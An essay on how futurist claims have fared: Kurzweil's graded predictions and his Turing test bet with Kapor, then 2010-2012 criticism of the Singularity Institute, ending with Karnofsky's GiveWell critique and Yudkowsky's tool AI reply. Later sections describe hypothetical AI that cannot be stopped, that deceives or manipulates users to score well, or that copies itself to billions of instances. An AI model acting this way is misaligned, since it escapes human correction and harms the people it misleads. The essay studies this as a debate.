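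Kurzweil has a point about the context, since he was plainly thinking of more than laptops. But he defended his grade by saying that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made the prediction, which is roughly true if only laptops count. He used this narrow definition for the starting point and a broader one for the result. If only laptops count in both years, the prediction was bold but wrong. If phones, cameras and music players also count, it was right but nearly empty, because most portable devices already lacked keyboards in 1999.

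### What moves a success rate

The number of predictions in a book depends on how the grader divides its claims. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately turns one miss into a 50% success rate. Splitting can also lower a score, as when Kurzweil's single mistake about how fast virtual reality would progress led to several failed predictions for 2019.

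For the same reason, 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 separate tests. Another reader noted that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes that would almost certainly all succeed or fail together.

Kurzweil defends his late predictions by saying that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, so a delay of a few years supports him. That is reasonable if the dispute is about whether something will happen at all. It is less useful to an investor, for whom timing matters. Kurzweil himself says he began forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and Rennie remarked that anyone who had built a business around self-driving cars on Kurzweil's schedule could be in trouble. Accepting predictions however late they come true also lets a score rise simply because time passes. Armstrong's volunteers had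 to judge 2019 as it was, so they could give no credit for most meetings and lessons moving online, which happened a few months later because of a pandemic.

Predictions that are already nearly true raise a score without showing much foresight. When Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, a reader asked what the chance rate was, and nobody could calculate it. Kurzweil's predictions should be compared with what other informed people expected in 1999, but hindsight makes those expectations hard to reconstruct. For example, China's rise as an economic power looks obvious now, but its growth could have stalled as Japan's did.

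*Futurist predictions*, by the programmer Dan Luu, graded a different list, from Wikipedia, which an admirer of Kurzweil had cited to support the 86% figure. Luu found 7% of it accurate. He thought Kurzweil "rounded up" evidence to fit his curves. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu put the actual annual increase at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Other futurists also scored poorly by Luu's standard, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions. Because a forecaster can score well by being cautious, these percentages are a poor guide to who is worth reading for ideas.

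Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can measure his calibration directly. But if he had been 90% sure of each one, the nine volunteers' grades would give him an average Brier score of about 0.43, leaving out the undecided cases. That is much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by assigning each prediction a 50% chance.

### The wager with Mitch Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions has a proper rule for deciding whether it came true, because he accepted a public challenge. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet against him. They staked $20,000 through the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation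 if Kurzweil does.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on for their bet. Three human judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people. A three-member committee chooses the judges and settles the remaining details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose the third member. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

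Kurzweil has not tried to claim success on weak evidence. In 2014 the backers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

Claims that a machine has passed the Turing test have since become much more serious. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time, then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, which covers a later version of the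 research, reports that models also passed in fifteen-minute conversations. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass in a Finnish-language test that researchers in Finland ran in May 2026 and 36 people completed.

These tests are easier to pass than the one in the wager. The wager's two-hour conversations are eight times as long as the longest of Jones and Bergen's, which gives a judge far more chances to notice contradictions, or answers that are too good for a person. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the model, GPT-4, for a human. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result does not show that a current model would also fail with no time limit.

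The bet therefore remains open, with three years to run. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*. That seems reasonable, or perhaps a little low after another year of progress. The main obstacle may be that developers have little reason to build a machine that hides its speed and knowledge for two hours. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

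Kurzweil had allowed for losing the bet narrowly. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet in that case, but Kurzweil argued that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". Under the agreed rules, that argument could not change who received the money.

### The 2029 date in late 2026

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. But Luu found that Kurzweil had moved his date for when life expectancy would start rising by more than one year annually, from 2011 to 2029.

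The 2029 date looks far better now than his overall record would have suggested, and critics can no longer call it absurd, as many did in 2010. By late 2026 general AI models could write software, do advanced mathematics and converse in many languages better than most people, though they do not match people at everything. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, word association and spotting objects in pictures, and found the gap narrowing. Whether AI reaches human level by 2029 will depend partly on which tasks people include, the same difficulty that arose over keyboards.

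Judging by the volunteers' grades alone, Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looked doubtful. Accuracy fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead, and this one was made thirty years ahead. Some readers suggested that the 2019 results were poor because Kurzweil expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Doubling the thirty years would move human-level AI from 2029 to 2059.

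The average hid a difference between subjects. A LessWrong reader who looked through the 2019 predictions noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his predictions about software did much better. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived in time, some only just. Kurzweil had spent his career on pattern recognition, so it makes sense to give his forecasts about AI more weight than those about medicine or virtual reality. His record on software supports the 2045 date less, because his vision of the Singularity also depends on biotechnology and nanotechnology.

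## Complaints of arrogance at the Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2012

Unlike Kurzweil, the Singularity Institute published almost no dated predictions that volunteers could later grade, so potential donors had to judge its arguments and its staff. Some of the sharpest criticism of both appeared on LessWrong, the institute's own forum, and much of it came from people who had donated or who shared the institute's worry about AI.

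### A donor asks for the numbers

In August 2010 a LessWrong member in Germany who wrote as XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). XiXiDu could follow much of the institute's reasoning but could not tell how likely its conclusions were. Supporters considered the probability of a disaster and the enormous harm it would do, and concluded that people should donate, but he could not find the data behind the probabilities. Estimates can support one another without any evidence behind them, like "a castle in the air". Nobody outside the institute had reviewed the work. XiXiDu also wondered why well-informed people such as Vinge, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not worried enough to back the institute.

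Yudkowsky first answered the point about other clever people. He referred XiXiDu to his essays on quantum mechanics and predicted that XiXiDu would find his smart friends and favourite novelists "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong". Readers also objected to a remark about low "g-factor" (general intelligence), which they took as calling doubters stupid. One thought many people shared XiXiDu's doubts but kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and that the replies had proved them right. Another said Yudkowsky had picked the weakest point to answer. Peter Norvig, whose credentials in AI were far stronger than Yudkowsky's, thought general AI was not worth attempting for another couple of decades.

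Then XiXiDu mentioned that he was a donor. Yudkowsky apologised, saying that he had mistaken XiXiDu for someone who "wants an excuse to stay on the sidelines", and that donors should say that they are donors when they write such posts. The apology was frank, but the reason for it is worrying, because where a probability comes from does not depend on whether the person asking is a donor.

Yudkowsky wrote his longer reply in a hurry before that year's Summit and asked readers to fill in the links. On donations, he advised multiplying the good each charity would do by the chance that its claims are true, then giving everything to the one that does most per extra dollar. Suppose $100 given to charity A has one chance in a thousand of doing 50,000 units of good, while $100 given to charity B will certainly do 40. A's expected value is 50, so splitting the money evenly would lower the expected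 value to 45. But if A's chance is really one in two thousand, its expected value falls to 25 and all the money should go to B. The rule is sound, and it makes the choice depend entirely on the probability XiXiDu was asking about. XiXiDu agreed that someone with a hundred hungry babies and food for ten should not divide it a hundred ways, but he wanted to know whether the babies were real or puppets.

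Another reader asked whether each step in the institute's argument was certain enough to make the whole argument certain. Ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the steps before them, have only a 35% chance of all being true. Yudkowsky replied that the positive arguments were short, and that most of the length came from refuting objections. The case for danger, for example, was that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly. He called such claims "antipredictions", meaning that they seem bold only to someone who has already assumed something more specific, such as that an AI will think like a person. A supporter added in a related discussion that several different technologies could lead to the same disaster. If there were five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one would lead to disaster would be 67%. The overall probability therefore depends heavily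 on whether every step must hold or any one route is enough, but someone still has to justify the 90% or the 20%.

Yudkowsky asked whether XiXiDu had better data, since "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy". That is true for a donor, because keeping the money is also a choice. XiXiDu replied that if someone put the chance that a particle collider would destroy the world at 75%, he would ask how they got the figure, and then ask experts with no connection to them. "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" he wrote. When a reader said XiXiDu just wanted a brochure, he answered that academics he had tried to interest in LessWrong raised the same objection, and that an answer buried in thousands of posts was not transparency.

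Supporters had a better reply about other experts' silence. One reported in the comments on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* that the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half" and thought an intelligence explosion would probably follow. Chalmers described a stigma around the subject and had not spoken publicly about it until the institute invited him to a Summit. Stigma can explain why experts keep quiet, but it doesn't show how many privately agree.

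Not all supporters were as confident as the institute's tone suggested. One who had provided more than 3% of its operating costs for the year thought it would very likely "fail in their mission in every way", but knew of no other group that came close. XiXiDu also wrote to outside experts, and one replied that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. A reader soon produced evidence that Yudkowsky had written a Python script. The discussion ran to 633 comments. In January 2011 XiXiDu improved the wording of his post and called it outdated, but did not change its conclusions.

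### How a speaker can harm a cause

A few days after XiXiDu's post, a graduate student in pure mathematics who wrote as multifoliaterose made a different complaint. He wanted more people to take existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future) seriously, and thought Yudkowsky was putting them off.

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argues that when a claim seems incredible, listeners think less of the speaker and, half-consciously, of the speaker's cause. They react more strongly if the claim sounds like a bid for status. Other people then avoid the subject so that nobody will associate them with it. A speaker can therefore make a danger worse by warning about it, even if the warning is correct.

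The main example multifoliaterose gave was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague would watch for another Eliezer Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could take over the project. According to multifoliaterose, most of the clever people he had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. He concluded that giving to the institute probably increased existential risk, and urged donors to withhold money until it made its staff more careful.

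Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, agreed that it had done some harm to the cause's reputation but thought its overall effect was positive. multifoliaterose understood Vassar to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's said he would rather have a few excellent allies than many mediocre ones, and was thinking about the top 5% of people. Both sides could be right about the facts. A speaker who recruits ten people and drives away thirty potential helpers still benefits the cause if each recruit is worth four of the others. But multifoliaterose was describing mathematicians, and an institute that hoped to solve Friendly AI with mathematics could hardly dismiss them as outside the top 5%.

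Some readers thought toning down the claims would be worse, because audiences notice hypocrisy. One had dreaded interviewers' questions about Yudkowsky's stranger beliefs, but was relieved each time by how reasonable a direct answer sounded. In a later post, multifoliaterose replied that a speaker can give the reasons before the conclusion without hiding anything.

Neither side had counted how many people the institute's perceived arrogance had put off. The critic relied on knowing some of them, and the supporters were all people who had stayed. The cause survived, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That counts against the worst fear, that arrogance would ruin the cause, though the institute may still have lost useful mathematicians in the meantime.

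### The dispute over self-doubt

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), multifoliaterose turned to Yudkowsky's character. Yudkowsky had advised readers to take no pride in confessing their biases, because what matters is having fewer of them. Multifoliaterose thought this advice was mistaken. He argued that people tend to reject evidence that hurts their self-image, and that taking pride in self-doubt makes such evidence a little easier to accept. He drew on his own experience of believing in high school that God had chosen him to save the human race.

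The critic multifoliaterose then went further and raised the possibility that Yudkowsky had "extreme delusions of grandeur". Another reader, JRMayne, had taken Yudkowsky to be claiming that he was the most important person in history. Yudkowsky had answered JRMayne without disputing this, and did not respond when multifoliaterose asked for a disclaimer. Multifoliaterose took the silence as confirmation. After a supporter called Airedale pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky had admitted that others might surpass him, multifoliaterose edited the post to say that he was now much less sure. The silence was poor evidence anyway, because the institute's staff were busy with the Summit and a workshop that followed it.

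Another reply separated the claims that the post had combined. If the world is in danger, and Friendly AI is possible and would remove that danger, then anyone who contributes even slightly to it is doing more important work than most people. Only the claim to be contributing is about the person making it, so only that claim can be vain. The critic accepted nearly all of this, and even granted that researchers on the problem could credibly think their work was worth more, in expectation, than that of 99.99% of people.

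That was a large concession from someone who had objected to Yudkowsky's sense of his own importance. It also connects his complaint with XiXiDu's. To a listener who doesn't accept the premises, a modest inference from them sounds like a man boasting that he will save the world. More careful phrasing would have helped, but the institute also needed to make the premises easier to check.

Airedale, a donor and former visiting fellow, doubted anyone at the institute would deny it had a public relations problem. But outsiders wrongly equated Yudkowsky with the institute, and his meteorite answer was partly about how few people wanted to do the work. Another reader of *The Importance of Self-Doubt* noted that Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had invited Yudkowsky to write two chapters of a book on global catastrophes. An established academic's good opinion is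 some evidence that Yudkowsky isn't a crank, though it doesn't show how likely he is to build Friendly AI.

### What the critic took back

Six weeks later multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, which lists eight of his own mistakes. He had started posting during the Summit, when the staff could not reply. He had offered little praise, written while upset and made personal criticisms before trying anything gentler. He had not shown his drafts to a supporter. Long conversations with Shulman had since shown him that he had "crucial misconceptions" about the institute's work and had not known about some of its valuable activities.

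One of his mistakes was imprecision. When he expressed very low confidence in "Eliezer's Friendly AI project", he meant the attempt to build a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer people, but at least one reader thought he meant everything Yudkowsky did, including his writing and advocacy. He also called the institute insufficiently transparent without explaining that he assumed most charities achieve much less than they promise, so readers thought he was singling it out.

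He did not withdraw the underlying concern. Commenting as Jonah S. on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, he had accepted a supporter's point that a donor need not be confident of reducing a risk, so long as the expected effect is good. But he added that people have to take special care to make sure an organisation really makes a positive difference. On manners, he conceded in 2012 that his criticism had been partly off-base, because he now saw that academic mathematicians have an unusually strong norm of modesty.

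In February 2014 he added notes to the posts, including *Other Existential Risks* (2010), in which he had questioned the institute's focus on AI. He wrote that MIRI had "evolved substantially" and that the criticisms no longer applied. In the note on the public relations post, he added that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative, and that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had thought. He was therefore partly correcting himself and partly giving MIRI credit for changing. The notes are weaker evidence of reform because they do not list the changes.

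### A former insider and the "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and the institute's former director of research, published an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea was that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that such an AI would be risky, but he saw no good argument that human extinction was very probable. He complained that the institute had never set out its argument in full, so he had to reconstruct it from essays and conversations.

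In Goertzel's reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complicated and fragile, so getting them almost right might not be good enough either, and an AI that improved itself quickly would leave no time for corrections. Goertzel's best objection was to the first step. Engineers design and teach minds rather than picking them at random, so the proportion of possible minds that are friendly is weak evidence about the ones people will build. This objection also weakens the short argument that Yudkowsky had given XiXiDu's readers two months earlier.

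Goertzel was less convincing when he suggested that great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with the universe that "militates against squashing other sentiences". Yudkowsky had once assumed something similar, and the institute changed its purpose when he abandoned that assumption. Goertzel also had a stake in the question, because he was trying to build general AI. One LessWrong reader recalled that Goertzel had run an AI company with more than a hundred employees and thought it was close to success when the dot-com bubble burst. That is a reason to distrust his optimism about timing, but it doesn't fix the problems with the argument about random minds.

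In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, and Goertzel began with the beliefs they shared, including that humanity is on a risky course. One reader found it strange that anyone thought the case for the Scary Idea was unwritten, since it was simple and only its first step was speculative. The reader thought that anyone who already believed in a Singularity and a "hard foom" (a very fast intelligence explosion) should find the case irrefutable. But that first step was a large part of what Goertzel doubted, so the reader had restated Goertzel's complaint.

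### The deletion of Roko's post

The institute already lacked goodwill when XiXiDu's post appeared. In July 2010 Roko, a regular contributor to LessWrong, had speculated there that a future superhuman AI, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Yudkowsky angrily rebuked him, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which he thought could harm people who dwelt on it. Roko removed his other posts and left.

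A newcomer who found much of the forum fascinating called the episode an "extreme PR disaster" and wrote that someone who knew nothing else about the site would be irrational not to suspect a cult. A longer-standing reader said it had significantly lowered their estimate of the institute's chances of success. Others thought the fuss was overdone. They argued that moderators at Hacker News, a popular technology forum, also removed posts without explanation, and that few people at the Summit were likely to have heard of Roko.

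An important difference from Hacker News is that the moderator here had also founded a charity that asked people to trust its reasoning about superhuman AI, and he had deleted an argument on that subject. Readers who wanted to judge his decision could not see what he had deleted. The deletion also did not fully contain the idea, since at least one supporter still had the text in a feed reader and was unmoved by it. A reader proposed warning vulnerable people and explaining why the idea was wrong, which would have protected them with less damage to trust. In the forum's favour, it left up multifoliaterose's posts, as he acknowledged.

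### The director asks about arrogance

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled going from intern to executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute. He had also written a post that used his own life to show the benefits of rationality training, and some people read it as a boast. A friend explained that Caltech undergraduates and academic mathematicians show their ability through their achievements and don't boast about it. Yudkowsky seemed to claim world-class mathematical ability without technical papers to support it, which suggested to them that he did not know the field.

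In January 2012 Muehlhauser asked LessWrong users for the most egregious examples of the institute's arrogance. He also asked which subjects it was too arrogant about, which it was not arrogant enough about, and what it should do about the problem.

Many readers told him to publish. One most wanted new formal results in mathematics, followed by a more careful tone, like Shulman's. Another recalled the institute saying it had enough work on decision theory for thirty or forty publishable papers, and asked where they were. Several suggested solving a hard problem in an established field, where outsiders could recognise success. A long-time donor said the shortage of papers was a main reason for wondering whether to keep giving. Others wanted less talk of saving the world, but one reader warned that nobody would fund a timid institute and said it should instead do something worthy of its boasts.

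Muehlhauser accepted some of this, but he defended the substance of the claims. He wrote that Yudkowsky's 2001 work on Friendly AI had been far ahead of its time and that people working on general AI at Google were coming round to its position. He also credited Yudkowsky with many admired essays and the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction of all time. Muehlhauser suspected that a two-hour conversation with Shulman would remove many people's doubts about the institute's abilities. One reader said that a stranger would hear the list of Yudkowsky's achievements as an eleven-year-old document that its author considered defunct, some esoteric blog posts and a rewritten children's story.

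XiXiDu supplied quotations, including Yudkowsky's account of leaving a mainstream AI conference early because he kept thinking, "What am I even doing here?" Muehlhauser replied that he could "smell the 'arrogance'" but asked whether any of the statements were false. XiXiDu and others said that this missed the point of a discussion about public relations. Another reader did address the truth of the statements, arguing that if the claim was that Yudkowsky understood AI better than almost all professionals, it was improbable to begin with, and believing it would require accomplishments clearly greater than theirs. That is the right standard, because people who cannot check a boast themselves need the speaker to provide evidence for it.

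Yudkowsky challenged anyone to find a place where he had called himself a mathematical genius. People at the institute could not recall him claiming world-class ability either, so at least one of the complaints seems to have been exaggerated. He thought critics had made up much of the "arrogance" because they were instinctively alarmed by anyone who aimed above their social status. He had once objected when Horgan psychoanalysed believers in the Singularity, but he was now doing much the same to his critics. Some of them may well have felt that alarm, but it would not explain why a loyal donor wanted to see papers.

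A reader later asked what had come of all the advice, and noted that the institute had published a paper on Yudkowsky's decision theory, which had attracted little notice outside the institute's own circle. In May 2012, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky set out a long list of objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser conceded to him that they were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

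## The GiveWell critique of 2012 and what came of it

Karnofsky's criticism was taken more seriously than readers' earlier complaints because comparing charities was his job. He had co-founded GiveWell in 2007, and donors had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. For years GiveWell kept to areas such as international aid, but GiveWell Labs, announced in 2011, could consider any cause. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. His colleagues agreed with that conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

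Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published his objections to the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, where its supporters would see them, and described three outcomes he would welcome. The institute might change his mind, in which case he would probably try to raise money for it. It might accept his objections and improve. Or it might refuse to change and lose donors to other projects. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. LessWrong users gave his post 323 points, compared with 152 for Yudkowsky's reply and 71 for Muehlhauser's. Votes are a crude measure, but these suggest that the forum's users were willing to hear a critic.

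### Three objections to the argument

As Karnofsky understood it, the institute thought someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. The AI would try to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is, and nobody could stop it. People value only a tiny subset of possible outcomes, so almost any formula would lead to disaster unless researchers first worked out how to write a Friendly one.

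Karnofsky doubted that such a theory could make anyone safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on an AI that it had formally argued was Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He quoted the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, who wrote that cryptographers with decades of practice still publish security proofs and later find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". An AI might also have the right goal but a mistaken picture of the world, and nobody might notice until it had substantially changed its surroundings. By the institute's own account, even a small error could be catastrophic. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%, but he gave good reasons not to risk the world's safety on a proof that nobody had tested by experiment.

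Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI, software that only reports answers to a user, unlike agent AI, which acts in pursuit of a goal. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because it has no goal of getting the car anywhere. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action and have the program explain its results instead. Nearly all existing software could run this way, including Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which could list its best answers with a score for each. A superhuman tool might also help researchers solve the problem of Friendliness and let them test a goal before giving it to an agent.

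The institute had published almost nothing about this possibility. It had discussed an "oracle" that answers questions, but Karnofsky thought it usually pictured a dangerous agent locked in a box. Some supporters had already told him that an AI able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act in order to gather data, but he thought it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others expected rival teams to race to build agents. Karnofsky answered that people reckless enough to do that would not slow down for a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was to stop them. This is his weakest reply, because even a reckless team might use a safety method if it was easy to use and already available.

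Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario needed too many things to be true at once. It assumed a sudden jump to general AI, but specialised programs might improve so much beforehand that they made any earlier theory useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also thought a useful AI might turn out to be Friendly as well, since the only way to tell whether Apple's assistant Siri was "intelligent" was to see whether it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. His other figure is consistent with this because it applies only if someone builds an AI on the institute's plan. Overall, he expected the institute's work to have no effect on the risk of extinction, but if it had any, he thought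 it would increase the risk.

### The charges against the organisation

Karnofsky judged the staff as well as the argument, because the institute was attempting something nobody had done before and donors could not rely on a method that had worked elsewhere. He had read a very large proportion of its public writing without finding a clear answer to his objections. He took that as a sign of poor general competence in a group whose aims included raising awareness of AI risk.

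Karnofsky also expected claims this important to have attracted more impressive endorsements. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no statement by either endorsing the institute's specific views. He thought they disagreed with the institute, based on their talks at the Summit. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

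More generally, Karnofsky complained that the institute had too few feedback loops, by which he meant ways of trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. A charity that is wrong about superhuman AI might not find out for decades. He thought the institute could have tested itself on something easier, such as a useful commercial invention. Its plans instead contained basic goals like a new website and vague ones like publishing more papers. He also thought it cared more about people who were already drawn to its ideas than about critics.

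This mattered more because the institute and its supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. Their main evidence was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of them, but he said they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as enjoyable essays on basketball wouldn't prove that their author could play. He wanted to see achievements, and he thought the unearned confidence was already doing harm. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its staff often seemed to blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of re-examining the arguments. He also thought the institute was too inclined to hire, and to take seriously, people who shared its preconceptions.

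Karnofsky also saw a gap between the institute's goals and its activities. It wanted to develop Friendly AI, but its core staff seemed to spend more of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky appeared to be concentrating on popular books. Finally, thieves had taken $118,803 from the institute in 2009, 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year, and Karnofsky had seen no satisfactory public explanation. He did credit the staff with a sincere wish to help the world, and he thought the new leadership was an improvement.

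### Why a tiny chance was not enough

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak, because the stakes justified funding a tiny chance of success. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The stranger can always promise enough to make paying look worthwhile, however unlikely he is to be honest.

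Karnofsky had explained on GiveWell's blog in 2011 why he would not pay. He argued that a donor should treat an estimate of a charity's impact as one piece of evidence and combine it with what is known about charities in general. Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a typical spread of 1 around that figure, and supporters of one charity estimate that it does 1,000. The donor should expect about 500 if that estimate has a typical error of 1, but only about 1.001 if the typical error is 1,000. The calculation assumes that charities' effects follow a bell curve, which makes an effect of 1,000 almost impossible from the start. If a few charities achieve thousands of times more than the rest, the donor should discount the claim much less.

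Karnofsky pointed out that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the institute also rejected the plea. He added that donors who cared about existential risk did not have to support the only group working on it. They could put the money in a fund for such work and wait, which would give the institute a reason to improve.

### What Muehlhauser conceded and changed

In a comment under the post, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database, almost no detailed tracking of what its major projects cost and very few peer-reviewed papers, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. By May 2012 it had a strategic plan and monthly progress reports, three or four people were checking its bank accounts, and it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than in all previous years combined. Muehlhauser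 said this meant the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of function, not that it looked great.

A colleague, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many had cost almost nothing and that several came straight from a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that "a gap in general rationality", rather than a lack of money, had held back many of the improvements. As an intern in 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky seems to have answered that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Another reader, who had seen the same problems at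 Wikimedia charities, thought the institute had been quite normal.

In July, Muehlhauser (2012) responded to the criticisms one by one in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it generally lacked impressive endorsements, which he said it had not tried very hard to get. He thought its staff were more rational than most people but that they, himself included, had often overestimated themselves. He defended the time spent on LessWrong and the Summit, arguing that the institute first had to find the talented mathematicians and the few million dollars a year that a research team would need. The institute had won judgments ordering the two former employees who committed the theft to repay everything, but it had so far recovered only several thousand dollars.

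Muehlhauser also restated the case for worrying about AI so that it needed fewer assumptions. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily, but that they will not necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds that they do, and it should start now because it may take a long time. This version does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Even without one, people might have enough spare computing power when they work out the software to go from one autonomous AI to ten billion by copying it.

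This was a better argument than the one Karnofsky had criticised, and it answers much of his complaint about the number of assumptions. But it is an argument for studying the problem and gives donors little reason to think that this institute could solve it. Muehlhauser also answered too quickly the claim that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably go wrong. He replied that not trying would be worse, which is true only if there is no safer course. He therefore had to show that tool AI was not a safer course, and for that he relied on Yudkowsky.

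### Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI

Yudkowsky had replied in June, almost entirely on the question of tools. He began by denying that tools would make the institute's work useless, and compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that an expert in selling oranges could not help sell bananas. He argued that a tool and an agent would both need a model of the world and a way to find good plans, so making either one safe would require people who could look at an AI's mathematics and tell what it would do in practice.

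Yudkowsky also argued that "just show me the plan" is much harder to write as a program than to say in English. The tool would have to understand what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, search among more plans than it could check, and explain its choice. Each part could go wrong. If programmers scored the tool by how well things turned out, it might tell the user something false that led to a good result, and if they scored it by the user's happiness, it might persuade the user to take drugs.

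Explanations might not help either. The true explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a tool offered a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, people could not work out for themselves whether the resulting protein would fold as the tool predicted. They would have to trust its advice without checking it, and a tool differs less from an agent when the user always does what it recommends.

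Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious solution. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and other pioneers had not proposed them, and the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI without mentioning them. Most software also acts without waiting for approval, as when a car applies stability control or a trading program places an order. AI programmers were generally more interested in building self-driving cars than a better Google Maps. He concluded that society needed full-time specialists to compare such designs, just as it needed specialists to compare charities.

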